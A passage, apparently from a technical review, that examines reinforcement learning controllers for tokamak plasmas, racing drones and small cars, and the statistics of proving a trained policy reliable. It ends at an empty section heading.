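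The PPO policy then controlled a real plasma in shot 203022. It took over at 1.5 seconds and adjusted the torque to bring the rotation towards its first target. When the target dropped at 3 seconds, the policy slightly raised the beam power, slightly reduced the torque and sharply increased the gas, and the rotation fell across the profile. Sonker and colleagues regard these responses as coordinated and physically meaningful, but a steady offset from the target remained.

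The cause of the fall in rotation is less clear than the response. The researchers say the gas alone couldn't have produced it, and the torque showed no sustained change. They suspect a nonlinear transient lowered the rotation, which then stayed at the lower level. The policy may have triggered the transient, but one shot isn't enough to establish that.

At 4.5 seconds the target changed again, to a profile close to the one the plasma already had. The policy made little change, yet the rotation near the core jumped. At about 5.2 seconds the rotation moved back towards the target without a correction from the policy. Sonker and colleagues looked for tearing instabilities and for large sawteeth, which are sudden collapses in the core, and found no clear evidence of either. They leave open whether the spike came from the plasma or from noise in the signals.

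### Why the machine differed from the models

Sonker and colleagues mainly blame the difference between the measurements used in training and those available on the machine. The training data contained smooth profiles that a program called Zipfit calculated after each shot. Those profiles aren't available during a shot, so on the machine the policy received estimates from RTCAKENN, a neural network whose output is noisier and fluctuates rapidly. The researchers tried to train a model on RTCAKENN data, but it learned poorly because of the noise.

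To prepare the policy, they added random noise to its inputs during training, increasing it until simulated performance began to suffer. Because this noise averages to zero, the training would do little to correct a consistent difference between the live estimates and Zipfit's at some depth, which could cause a steady offset. The policy also received the current tracking error but not the accumulated error, so it had no built-in integral term.

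The researchers later ran the policy in simulation with a similar pattern of targets, and it tracked them well. The simulated run used Zipfit profiles and had no actuator delays, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the measurements. Adding RTCAKENN-style noise and bias to the policy's inputs in simulation would be an easy way to isolate that effect.

The gyrotrons, which produce the microwaves, and the neutral beams also didn't always respond properly during the session. The models had learned from more than a decade of data, and engineers had upgraded DIII-D several times in that period, so repeating an old shot's commands no longer reproduces the old plasma. Training on different samples of the shots captures only some of this change, so a model may average over versions of the machine that no longer exist.

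### Scoring a policy without the machine

The researchers tested the PPO policy on the same 25 models they had used to train it. Each simulated shot in training used a single model, while in testing they averaged the predictions of all 25 at every step. Averaging reduces errors that differ between models but keeps those they share, so a policy that had learned to exploit a shared error would also benefit from it in the test.

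This weakens the comparison between PPO and EDAC, which learned from the records directly and finished only 2.6 behind. It also makes the score of 29.5 a poor forecast of the error on the machine. PPO's win still has some meaning, because several methods that trained in the same models finished far behind.

In principle, researchers could score a policy from the records without any model. Importance sampling, as Levine and colleagues explain, weights each recorded run by how much more likely the new policy was to produce its actions than the old controller $\pi_\beta$:

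$$w = \prod_{t=0}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

If the new policy were 10% more likely than the old one to choose each action in a 200-step shot, that shot's weight would be about 190 million, and a few shots would dominate the estimate. Variants of the method reduce the problem, but often not by enough.

Char and colleagues partly separated training from testing in 2023. They chose their settings using a second set of models for evaluation, which had also learned from the most recent 10% of shots. They then trained the final policies in those evaluation models and chose the one that did best on shots they had still held back.

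### RL4F, a shared benchmark

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion* (Bao, Sonker and colleagues, 2026) introduces RL4F, a benchmark that covers the plasma's rotation, density, temperature and pressure profiles. The researchers trained a reference ensemble of models on real DIII-D shots, then replayed the recorded commands through it to produce 5,882 simulated shots. Methods learn only from 5,282 of these, and any method that needs a model must build its own. The reference ensemble then scores each policy on 300 held-out shots. The code and data are public, so other groups can repeat the comparison.

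A policy can therefore no longer train in the model used to evaluate it. The table compares some of the rotation results with the earlier ones. The two sets of errors come from different shots, so only the rankings are comparable.

| Method | How it learns | Error in Sonker and colleagues | Error in RL4F |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | In learned models, without a penalty | 29.5 | 9.4 |
| EDAC | From the records, with many critics | 32.1 | 13.3 |
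| MOBILE | In learned models, with an uncertainty penalty | 33.0 | 26.9 |
| GCIL | By imitating past control | 36.5 | 17.8 |
| RAMBO | In learned models made deliberately pessimistic | 40.1 | 8.0 |
| CQL | From the records, with low values for untried actions | 80.8 | 13.6 |
| MOPO | In learned models, with an uncertainty penalty | 84.6 | 8.7 |

MOPO went from second worst of 13 to third best of 12, while MOBILE went from third best to last. Tuning may explain part of these changes. For RL4F, the researchers tuned each method on separate validation shots, and the best penalty for MOPO was 0.5 on rotation but 5 on density. Rankings also changed between tasks, with RAMBO best on rotation and worst on density. Plain imitation beat five of the 11 RL methods on density.

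The ranking of methods in an earlier simulation was no more reliable. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced ROMBRL and tested it on tokamak tasks, using a learned model of DIII-D as the "ground truth". Sonker and colleagues later found that ROMBRL had the largest error of all 13 methods.

RL4F also doesn't test how well the reference ensemble represents DIII-D. On held-out real shots, the ensemble explained 45% of the variance in the main component of rotation. Models trained on the simulated shots explained 91% of it on held-out simulated data. The benchmark is therefore much easier to predict than the tokamak, partly because a network of the same design as those models generated the simulated data. A method that works only when its model is accurate could do well in RL4F and fail on DIII-D.

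Bao and colleagues write that experiments have verified that policies trained on the same ensemble are effective on DIII-D. Their evidence is the rotation experiment, which is weak support because of the steady offset and the unexplained spike. Elsewhere they say more cautiously that a good score does not replace validation on a real device. The benchmark also uses only DIII-D data, and they don't know whether the model or the ranking of methods would carry over to another tokamak. Data from a second machine would help answer that, but testing whether a better RL4F score means better control requires real shots.

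### Avoiding tearing instabilities

The outcome of an earlier DIII-D experiment didn't depend on a learned model's score. Seo and colleagues wanted high plasma pressure without a tearing instability, which often leads to a disruption. Physics simulations of tearing are too slow for real-time control, so the researchers trained a network on past shots to predict, 25 milliseconds ahead, the pressure and the likelihood of tearing, which they call tearability.

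If $\beta_N$ is the predicted normalised pressure, $T$ the tearability between 0 and 1, and $k$ a threshold, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases}\beta_N & \text{if } T < k\\ k - T & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With $k = 0.5$, a pressure of 2.3 gives a reward of 2.3 when the tearability is 0.4, but −0.1 when it is 0.6. The policy therefore learns to prioritize staying below the threshold over raising the pressure. Its inputs are five plasma profiles, and it sets the total beam power and the triangularity of the plasma's upper part.

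Each training step started from a recorded plasma state and used a single prediction from the model. This kept the model's errors from building up over a long simulated run, but it also limited what the policy could learn about the later consequences of its actions.

| Control | What happened |
|---|---|
| Classical, target pressure 2.3 | Tearing at 2.6 seconds, disruption at 3.1 seconds |
| Classical, target pressure 1.7 | Stable |
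| Policy, $k = 0.2$ | Large instability at 5.5 seconds, then disruption |
| Policy, $k = 0.5$ | No disruptive instability before the planned end |
| Policy, $k = 0.7$ | No disruptive instability before the planned end |
| Policy, with microwave heating added | Separate loss of current control at 3.1 seconds, later disruption |

The most cautious policy failed because its training left out the minimum beam power that engineers had set to keep the plasma in its high-confinement state. When the instability approached, the policy called for less power, but the beam power was already at the minimum. Seo and colleagues infer that the threshold needs an optimal value, though they ran only one shot at each setting.

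They also report that tearability stayed just below 0.5 in the middle case. This is weak evidence, because they calculated it afterwards with the same kind of learned model they had used to train the policy. The plasma's survival is better evidence. Before the policy took control, every shot in the session except the low-pressure one disrupted, and afterwards only two did. However, this contrast looks stronger than it is, because it counts shots in which tearing began before the policy could start as failures without the policy.

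*Multi-Timescale Dynamics Model Bayesian Optimization for Plasma Stabilization in Tokamaks* (2025) also used learned models to avoid tearing on DIII-D, but chose the commands before each shot instead of adjusting them live. Four of eight runs avoided tearing, in conditions where 77% of past shots had tearing. If each run had only the historical 23% chance of staying stable, four or more of the eight would stay stable about 9% of the time.

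## Control at the physical limit: racing drones and cars

In the tearing experiments, the policy received more reward for raising the plasma's pressure, as long as an instability stayed unlikely. Racing involves a similar tradeoff, because the fastest lap is usually among those that come closest to losing control. But a racing controller has only milliseconds to correct an error and may face opponents.

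### Tyres and rotors at their limits

A tyre produces sideways force when it points at a slight angle, called the slip angle, to its direction of travel. *Race to Recovery* (Ilie, Cabral and Givigi, 2026) explains that this force grows in proportion to the slip angle at first, peaks near the limit of friction and then falls as the tyre begins to slide. Ordinary driving stays in the proportional range. Beyond the peak, a controller that responds to a growing error by steering further reduces the sideways force.

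Braking and cornering also draw on the same supply of grip:

$$F_x^2 + F_y^2 \le (\mu F_z)^2$$

Here $F_x$ is the braking or driving force, $F_y$ the sideways force, $\mu$ the coefficient of friction and $F_z$ the load on the tyre. A tyre that can supply 5,000 newtons has 4,000 left for cornering when braking uses 3,000, but only 1,400 when braking uses 4,800.

Drones have a comparable limit. A quadrotor turns by running some of its four rotors faster than others, and a rotor already at full speed can't speed up to turn the drone harder.

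Small delays matter more at high speed. A full-size racing car at 250 km/h travels about 70 cm in 10 milliseconds. Opponents add uncertainty that a more accurate physics model can't remove, because their actions depend partly on what the controller does.

### Drones against champions

In 2022 a drone called Swift became the first to beat champion pilots in head-to-head races, and its developers published the work in 2023. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports that Swift won several heats on an indoor track and set the fastest time, with a top speed of about 22 metres a second. The developers used deep RL only to train its control policy, which set total thrust and rotation rates, as a human pilot does. Other software estimated the drone's position using a stereo camera and a network that detected the gates. The developers trained a correction for errors in that estimate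 using motion capture, in which fixed cameras track an object precisely.

The organisers of a drone racing competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 didn't allow teams to use external tracking or measure the track precisely. Each drone had one camera and a set of inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. The course had 11 gates with openings 1.5 metres wide, and a race was two laps.

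Bahnam and colleagues at Delft University of Technology won with a system called MonoRace. A neural network trained on labelled images marks the gates in the camera image. Conventional software locates the gates' corners, calculates the drone's position from them and combines it with the inertial measurements. A small deep RL policy, with three layers of 64 neurons, then turns the estimated state into four motor commands 500 times a second. Swift had a separate inner controller for the motors, whose behaviour is hard to predict when they are close to their limits.

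The Delft drone beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. It finished its first two heats in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, while the best human time listed for any heat was 19.14 seconds. The drone was clearly faster, but we can't compare two completed runs in any of its heats, because the official results list no times for its human opponents in those heats and no time for the drone in the final.

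Faster policies were also less reliable. The team's most reliable policy took about 23 seconds and completed 88% of its 43 flights. The policy that won the solo time trial took about 17 seconds and completed five of seven. In simulation, with the physics varied by up to 30%, all the policies succeeded about 90% of the time. The simulator predicted lap times well but crash rates less well, because it didn't accurately model errors in the camera-based position estimate.

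Both of the faster policy's crashes began with errors in the position estimate. Hard turns and vibration pushed the accelerometer past its 16 g limit, so it gave false readings and the estimate drifted. The team added a check that replaces such readings with accelerations predicted by a model of the drone. Two of four flights succeeded before the change, and all three succeeded after it. If the success rate were still 50%, three straight successes would happen one time in eight, so the flights alone are weak evidence that the change helped. A replay of the recorded data is stronger evidence, because the corrected software accurately reconstructed the path of a drone that had hit a gate.

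The system was more robust to a faulty camera cable. One drone completed both laps with half of its images corrupted, but another crashed when corruption reached 75%.

In a separate race with four autonomous drones on the track at once, MonoRace came third. It took off first and caught up with slower drones, but it could not detect them and flew into one. This limitation had not mattered against the human pilots.

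### Learning from images to motors

MonoRace trained its policy as if the position estimate were always correct. End-to-end training removes the boundary between estimation and control, so the policy can learn to act on imperfect information. *SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy that maps images of the gates and the measured rotation and motor speeds to motor commands. On a real drone, the policy reached 21 metres a second and accelerations of 6 g, with all computation on board.

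Like several of the offline methods, SkyDreamer trains its policy inside a learned model, called a world model. During training, the world model must also estimate values that only the simulator supplies, such as the drone's true position and the angle of its camera. Engineers can read these estimates in flight and notice when the estimated position is wrong, but they still can't tell from them why a given position leads to a given command.

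A crash or repair could shift MonoRace's camera, and the team then had to fly the course with a safer policy and recalibrate from the recording. SkyDreamer avoids this step by estimating the camera angle as it flies. It also estimates the highest speed the motors can still reach as the battery drains, and adjusts its path to suit.

"End-to-end" is a slight overstatement because a separate network marks the gates before the policy receives the image. The policy also needs a map of the track. Verraest and colleagues describe its performance as "likely" at champion level, but they base this on acceleration rather than on races against champions.

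### Training against an opponent

Most drone-racing policies train alone and earn a reward for progress, $r_t = d_{t-1} - d_t$, where $d_t$ is the distance to the next gate. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) instead trained two policies against each other, without rewarding speed directly. A drone earned 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing it behind and 50 for completing a lap in the lead, with small penalties for crashes and fast rotation.

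With the progress reward, a lone simulated drone completed every run on a simple track but none after the researchers added obstacles. Avoiding an obstacle meant first flying away from the next gate, which the reward penalises. The policies trained by competition could handle the obstacles and won 91% of simulated races on average against the alternatives. They also learned to block an opponent and to slow down once it had crashed.

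Competitive training also seemed to narrow the sim-to-real gap. On real 32-gram drones, the average speed differed from simulation by 0.43 metres per second after competitive training, compared with 0.76 when the policy trained alone and was rewarded for progress. The competitive policy also crashed less on the real drones, although neither policy had crashed on that track in simulation. The researchers suspect that an opponent acts as domain randomisation, because its changing behaviour exposes the policy to more situations, but they didn't test this.

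A policy trained with rewards for both progress and overtaking flew badly on the real drones and beat nobody. Yet all three of its races against the competitive policy ended in draws, because the competitive policy crashed each time, twice when it had a clear lead. The competitive policy had not trained against opponents that flew so erratically. Three races are too few to estimate a crash rate, but they show that a policy that beats strong opponents isn't necessarily safe near weak ones.

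### Small cars on unfamiliar tracks

Many car-racing researchers use 1:10-scale cars, which are cheap to crash. Researchers commonly train these cars with residual learning, in which a network learns corrections to a classical controller's commands. The car can drive from the start of training, but the network must keep overriding the classical controller's bad commands.

Trumpp, Hoornaert and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Real-World Autonomous Racing via Attenuated Residual Policy Optimization*, gradually remove the classical controller during training. The average command is

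$$a = (1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{classical}} + a_{\text{network}}$$

where $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first quarter of training. Suppose the classical controller asks for 4 metres a second where 5 would be best. At first the network has to add 1. When $\alpha$ reaches 0.5, the classical part contributes only 2 and the network must supply 3, and eventually it supplies all 5. The finished policy relies mainly on a laser scanner and needs no map, although the classical controller that guided its training did.

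The researchers trained on 15 simulated tracks and tested on six others. The times below are for five laps, and each collision adds 5 seconds.

| Controller | Average time on unseen tracks | Collisions per lap |
|---|---|---|
| Classical, steers towards the widest gap | 66.0 s | 0 |
| Classical, follows a planned line | 53.7 s | 0 |
| Standard deep RL | 51.8 s | 0.07 |
| Standard residual learning | 58.0 s | 0.22 |
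| Residual learning, classical part removed | 47.1 s | 0 |

Standard residual learning averaged only 0.01 collisions per lap on the training tracks, which gave little warning of its collisions on the six unseen tracks. Nearly all of those happened on one track, where it hit a wall more than once a lap. Like the new method, the two classical controllers, which were tuned to avoid collisions, had none, so the new method's advantage over them is speed.

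The new policy completed five laps in 30.5 seconds on a real track not used in training, about 2 seconds slower than in simulation. Standard deep RL took 34.4 seconds. Trumpp and colleagues acknowledge that removing the classical controller also removes the explicit limits that engineers could have verified.

### Recovering from a skid

Ilie and colleagues applied racing skill to recovering from skids. Electronic stability control, standard in production cars, tries to prevent a skid but does little once the car is sliding. Rally drivers can keep control during a slide by balancing steering against throttle. The researchers first trained a policy to race in simulation, where it learned to drift through corners because that was fastest. They then continued training it with a new reward for returning quickly to straight driving within a lane.

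They tested it from 294 simulated loss-of-control states, many far more extreme than those in its training. It recovered from 109, compared with 94 for a policy trained only to recover and 95 for one trained only to race. Giving the recovery-only policy a wider range of starting states didn't help, so the benefit seems to come from racing itself. MPC recovered from 43 states. The Stanley controller, a classical method that steers according to the car's heading and its distance from a planned line, recovered from 38.

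The researchers then ran the policy and the Stanley controller on a 1:10-scale car, starting from three kinds of skid. They discarded one corrupted run, leaving 179. Sideslip is the angle between the direction the car points and the direction it moves.

| Starting state | Typical sideslip | Typical rotation | Policy recovered | Stanley recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 6° | 45° per second | 30 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
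| Medium | 19° | 92° per second | 28 of 29 | 4 of 30 |
| Hard | 28° | 120° per second | 15 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The difference is too large to be chance, but the Stanley controller is a weak baseline. It only steers, and the researchers held the requested speed constant, so it couldn't brake or accelerate out of a skid. They didn't run MPC on the real car. The 50% figure also averages over skids of differing severity, because replaying the same commands didn't reproduce the same state. In the middle half of the hard runs, the rotation rate ranged from 70° to 176° per second. The policy may have recovered reliably from the milder skids and failed in the worst ones, which would be more useful to know than the average.

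### When computation is late

In *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing*, Maghsoumi and Fallah (2026) argue that the worst delay often matters more than the average one, since a single late command can destabilise a car near its limit. They also expect performance to collapse suddenly as delay grows. Their paper proposes ways to measure these effects but contains no experiments.

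Trumpp and colleagues report an average delay of 3.5 milliseconds for their policy on a small racing car, compared with a published average of 7.5 milliseconds for a system that must also locate the car on a map. The two systems ran on different processors, and neither figure is a worst case. The car receives only 40 commands a second, one every 25 milliseconds, so avoiding an occasional long delay may matter more than saving 4 milliseconds on average.

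MonoRace reduces the risk of late motor commands by processing camera images on one processor and running the policy on another. The camera supplies 90 images a second, while the policy runs 500 times a second and uses inertial measurements between images. A late image makes the position estimate less accurate, but the motors still receive commands on time.

Maghsoumi and Fallah recommend adding artificial delay in simulation until control fails, and reporting how long the slowest 1% or 5% of calculations take. They also warn of a "performance flip", where the best policy in simulation does worse than other policies on the real machine. Researchers can detect this only by running several policies on the real vehicle, as the Delft team did.

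### Does reinforcement learning optimise a better objective?

Optimal control usually divides racing into two problems. A planner calculates a fast path, and a controller then follows it by minimising an error such as

$$\sum_{k=0}^{N} \left\| x_k - x_k^{\text{ref}} \right\|^2$$

where $x_k$ is the predicted state and $x_k^{\text{ref}}$ the planned one. If a gust pushes a drone off its path, the controller steers back towards the plan, even when a new path to the next gate would be faster. A policy trained for progress has no plan to return to. In *Reaching the limit in autonomous racing* (2023), which Ilie and colleagues quote, Song and colleagues concluded that RL wins because it pursues a better objective, and not because it is better at optimising.

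Optimal control doesn't have to follow a fixed path. Model predictive contouring control maximises progress along the track directly, and Ilie and colleagues point out that an early Gran Turismo policy pursued the same objective. When a policy beats this kind of controller, its advantage must therefore come from something other than the objective. The likely reason is that MPC has to solve its optimisation problem again at every cycle, which limits how detailed its model can be and how far ahead it can predict, while a policy does most of its computation during training.

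The recovery experiment can't separate these explanations. Its MPC had a different objective, which penalised sideways motion, and used a simpler tyre model than the policy's simulator because the full model was too slow to solve in real time. Ilie and colleagues don't claim to have beaten the best MPC. They cite a 2025 study by Czechmanowski and colleagues in which a policy on a 1:8-scale car beat both expert drivers and a state-of-the-art MPC. That study is stronger evidence that RL can outperform MPC, but it doesn't by itself show why.

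Pasumarti and colleagues tested the objective more cleanly by changing the reward while keeping the simulator and drone the same. They argue that a progress reward is close to a path-following objective, since it favours the straight line between gates. Policies rewarded for winning beat the progress-trained one in all 50 simulated races on the simple track and 42 of 50 on a harder one, which supports the idea that the objective matters.

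But the same experiments show that a reward closer to the real goal can be harder to learn from. On the simple track, a drone trained alone with rewards for gates and laps took 5.29 seconds a lap, while one trained on progress took 4.76. With obstacles on that track, the drone trained on gates and laps completed 98% of its runs and the other completed none, so the gate and lap rewards could help even without an opponent. Neither drone completed a run on the harder track with obstacles. Song and colleagues' explanation is therefore plausible but incomplete. Running an MPC with the policy's objective and tyre model in a slowed-down simulation, where computing time wouldn't matter, would show how much of the policy's advantage remains.

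### The Imola race

On 5 September 2026, the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League held Europe's first race between several driverless cars, at the Imola circuit in Italy. Five teams entered identical cars running their own software. Awan (2026) gives the fullest account of the race in *A2RL holds Europe’s first multi-car autonomous race at Imola*. The car from TUM, the reigning champion, returned to the pits with a technical problem before the start. Unimore led and set the fastest lap until its car stopped with another technical problem. PoliMOVE, less than a second behind, ran into the back of it, which ended the race for both.

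Kinetiz took the lead and won the 12-lap race by almost 11 seconds (Al Zaabi, 2026, *UAE team Kinetiz triumphs as driverless racing series A2RL makes Imola debut*). It had qualified fourth, 2.9 seconds a lap slower than Unimore (NTU Singapore, 2026, *Singapore team wins world’s first multi-car autonomous race in Europe*). All three cars that had qualified ahead of it had dropped out, so the result depended more on reliability than on speed.

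These accounts don't specify which parts of any team's software were learned. NTU Singapore, a partner in Kinetiz, says its team's software includes localisation, perception, prediction, planning and control, but engineers can build any of these with or without learning. The best clue is a 2026 paper by Shan, Lou and colleagues from NTU and K2, another Kinetiz partner. *Toward the Cognitive-Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* describes a research system that combines a conventional model of the car with a learned correction and uses a network to predict opponents' movements. The system successfully handled 88.3% of simulated encounters. The paper predates Imola, and NTU Singapore's account of the win doesn't mention the system.

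Awan describes a technical fault followed by a collision that the second car couldn't avoid. Classical software could have failed in the same way, so there is no basis for blaming the crash on RL.

A similar collision happened in the league's 2025 final. According to TUM's *Triumph in Abu Dhabi*, Unimore was leading when it came up behind a very slow car that didn't react, and hit it. MonoRace's collision also involved a slower vehicle ahead. Three incidents are too few to show how often this happens, but they suggest that tests should include slow and stopped vehicles as well as fast rivals.

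### From the track to the road

Racing teams usually know the course in advance. RACER's *A2RL takes autonomous racing to the next level at Imola* (2026) reports that the organisers supplied a digital scan of the circuit for the simulator before Imola, and the teams had nine days of testing there. MonoRace and SkyDreamer needed to know where the gates were. Trumpp and colleagues' policy handles new layouts, but only between walls its scanner can detect.

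Racing also rewards risks that no road authority would accept. The Delft team used its fastest policies against the human pilots and kept the steadier ones for jobs such as recalibrating the camera. Even the steadiest policy failed in about one flight in nine, although development or hardware problems caused most of those failures. A fast lap is good evidence that a policy can control a vehicle near its limit, but not that it rarely fails.

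Of these systems, the recovery policy is the closest to use on roads, but much about how it would transfer is unknown. Motion capture supplied most of its measurements, and the car skidded at 3 to 4 metres a second on a smooth floor, along a straight lane with no traffic. Its simulator treats each pair of wheels as one, so it can't represent a road with ice under only the left-hand tyres. The researchers also chose when the policy took over. In a production car, software would have to recognise the skid from onboard sensors, and a mistaken intervention could cause an accident. The researchers plan to test curved roads and noisier measurements next.

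Other road users are harder to handle because nobody can list all the ways they might behave. Pasumarti and colleagues suggest more varied opponents in training and policies that adapt during a race, but leave both to future work. Another option is to train opponents specifically to find a policy's weaknesses. It isn't clear how much variety would be enough, even for two drones on a small indoor track.

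## Testing: how much evidence a trained policy needs

The skid-recovery policy brought its small car back under control in all 30 easy tests. A policy that failed 9.5% of the time would pass 30 such tests in a row about once in 20 tries. A perfect score therefore doesn't always rule out a failure rate too high for an expensive machine.

### What a run of successes proves

Suppose a policy fails each test with probability $p$, independently of the other tests. It then passes $n$ tests in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that makes this probability 5%:

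$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} \quad \text{for large } n$$

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, the 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, there would have been at most a 5% chance of seeing no failures. It is not the probability that the policy is safe. If one run fails, an engineer needs about 4,700 runs instead of 3,000 to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence.

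Comparing two policies also takes many trials. According to *Physical AI* (2026), an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 60% and a 70% success rate requires about 356 trials per policy. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduces a test that can reduce the number by letting researchers stop as soon as the difference is clear, without raising the risk of a wrong answer. More detailed scoring can also help. In one comparison reported in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a continuous score reduced the number of trials needed from 80 to 18. These methods make it easier to rank policies, but 30 runs are still too few to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

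An assessor with other evidence can start from a stated degree of belief. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe a cautious way of doing this, called conservative Bayesian inference. Suppose an assessor is confident to degree $\theta$ that the failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$, and wants to show that it is no higher than $b$. The method assumes the least favourable rates that fit this belief, which are $\varepsilon$ if the assessor is right and just above $b$ if not. After $n$ clean runs, the confidence that the rate is within $b$ is at least

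$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 1 in 10,000 and $b$ is 1 in 1,000, an assessor who starts 90% confident reaches 95% after about 830 clean runs, while one who starts 50% confident needs about 3,270. The shorter test is justified only to the extent that the assessor has good reasons for the higher initial confidence. A classical design may have a stability proof or years of service to support it, but a newly trained network usually has neither.

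### Why real trials prove less

All of these calculations assume independent tests under the conditions of actual use. If engineers run 100 tests in ten sessions, and a sensor's calibration determines the outcome of each whole session, then 100 clean runs provide about as much evidence as ten independent ones, and the bound rises from 3% to 26%. *Physical AI* lists shared equipment, shared operators and continuous operation as ways robot trials become linked.

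Salako and Zhao list several reasons why software failures cluster. The inputs may drift into a region that the software handles badly and stay there, a first failure may corrupt the software's internal state, or the surroundings may become steadily harsher, as when an aircraft flies into bad weather. When failures cluster, assuming that runs are independent can make a reliability claim too optimistic. In some of their scenarios, a record with no failures gives less confidence than one with a few, probably because isolated failures show that one run doesn't simply repeat the last.

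For a claim about how a robot hand handles unfamiliar objects, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* recommends counting objects instead of attempts. By the same logic, the evidence that a racing policy can handle new tracks grows with the number of tracks it is tested on, not the number of laps on each.

Records need to show how each run failed. A monitor that can order a car to brake may do so for no reason or fail to do so when it should, and a log that records only "failure" doesn't separate the two. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that such logs can support dangerously optimistic claims even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

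### What an average hides

Adishchev and colleagues tested their EAST policy on 1,024 simulated scenarios, spread evenly over 11 quantities such as the plasma's current, density and minor radius (half its width). They ran each scenario once, for up to 1.2 seconds. The table groups the results by target current.

| Target current | Became diverted | Stayed diverted for at least 0.5 s | Still diverted at the end |
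|---|---|---|---|
| 200–250 kA | 100% | 85% | 73% |
| 250–300 kA | 98% | 84% | 74% |
| 300–350 kA | 59% | 33% | 28% |
| All | 86% | 67% | 58% |

The overall figure of 58% doesn't match the result for any of the three groups. It also depends on the range of targets the researchers chose, and would have been about 73% if they had tested no targets above 300 kA.

Adishchev and colleagues believe that the failing targets, which combine a high current with a small plasma, may be impossible to reach without external heating. They found that a plasma is likely to become diverted if its minor radius in centimetres exceeds $0.204\,I - 37.8$, where $I$ is the target current in kiloamperes. At 300 kA this threshold is 23.5 cm, which is below the smallest radius they tested. At 350 kA it is 33.7 cm, and the largest radius they tested was 36 cm. For targets spread evenly between 300 and 350 kA, the rule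 predicts that about 61% of plasmas will become diverted, close to the actual 59%.

A physical limit would produce this pattern, but so would a policy that hadn't learned the hardest part of its task. Researchers could test this by giving the failed targets to another controller or an optimiser, since a single success would show that the target was reachable. A physical limit also doesn't explain the results at lower currents. Below 300 kA, almost every plasma became diverted, but more than a quarter of the runs ended early, making up about two-fifths of all early endings. Adishchev and colleagues call targets below 300 kA reliably reachable, which is true of forming a diverted plasma but not of keeping it.

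Like an average, a poorly chosen measure can hide failures. When the robot maker ANYbotics tested a four-legged robot on a staircase, the standard policy completed 49 of 50 trips up and down. *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues, 2026) reports that a lower leg hit the stairs in 33 of the trips. A policy that had trained more often on risky situations had no such collisions in 50 trips, but that is too few trips to rule out a collision rate as high as 5.8%. In a separate test of crossing a step, the new training method cut leg collisions by 63% compared with one alternative but doubled the number of foot scuffs, which the safety measure used in training didn't include.

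### One good policy and the method behind it

A trained policy depends partly on chance, because the program picks the network's first weights and its exploratory actions at random. A number called the seed determines these random choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts that when Henderson and colleagues trained leading algorithms on simulated robots in 2018, changing only the seed, the learning curves sometimes didn't overlap. In 2021 Agarwal and colleagues found that, on a set of Atari games, comparing averages of five runs per game would show a nonexistent improvement more than half the time. They proposed averaging only the middle half of the runs, which makes comparisons between algorithms steadier. Safety testers can't use that average alone, because it discards the worst quarter of the policies.

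Results still vary widely between training runs. Tomilin and colleagues trained their safe RL methods with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks and estimated how far the measured average might be from the true one. The margin was about 90% of the average with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, the margin was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs had happened to give similar results. Even repeating a run can give a different result. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), the returns of paired reruns on a simulated driving task differed by up to 47%. In four of the five pairs, the safety cost of one run was at some point more than double that of the other.

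Making training repeatable doesn't make it reliable, because results can still vary with the random seed. When *GzDRL* (2026) repeated a simulated drone's hover training five times with the same seed, the five policies were identical. With five different seeds, the final return varied by about 7%. Seeds also matter on real machines. ANYbotics trained its standard policy with three seeds and tested each resulting policy on 100 step crossings. The number of crossings with a leg collision averaged 26, with a standard deviation of 9.

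Some differences between seeds show up only after transfer. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some policies for inserting a peg learned to drop it above the hole and catch it at a better angle. This worked in simulation but needed timing that the real gripper couldn't reliably match. The researchers therefore disturbed each policy's commands in simulation and chose the policy that coped best. They found that how well a policy coped was a good guide to its performance on the robot. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025) describes the usual way of choosing a policy as largely trial and error.

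Choosing the policy with the best test score also inflates the estimate of how often it succeeds. Suppose engineers test 20 policies ten times each, and every policy succeeds 80% of the time. There is a 90% chance that at least one will get a perfect score, although none is better than the rest. The chosen policy needs a new set of tests to measure its success rate.

All the EAST results come from one checkpoint, a version of the policy saved during training. The 1,024 scenarios are good evidence about that version, but they don't show whether another training run would do as well. This matters most where engineers plan to retrain often, for instance whenever a tokamak needs a new plasma shape. *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026) gives 5 to 20 random seeds as standard practice in research on controlling physical systems.

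### Searching for failures

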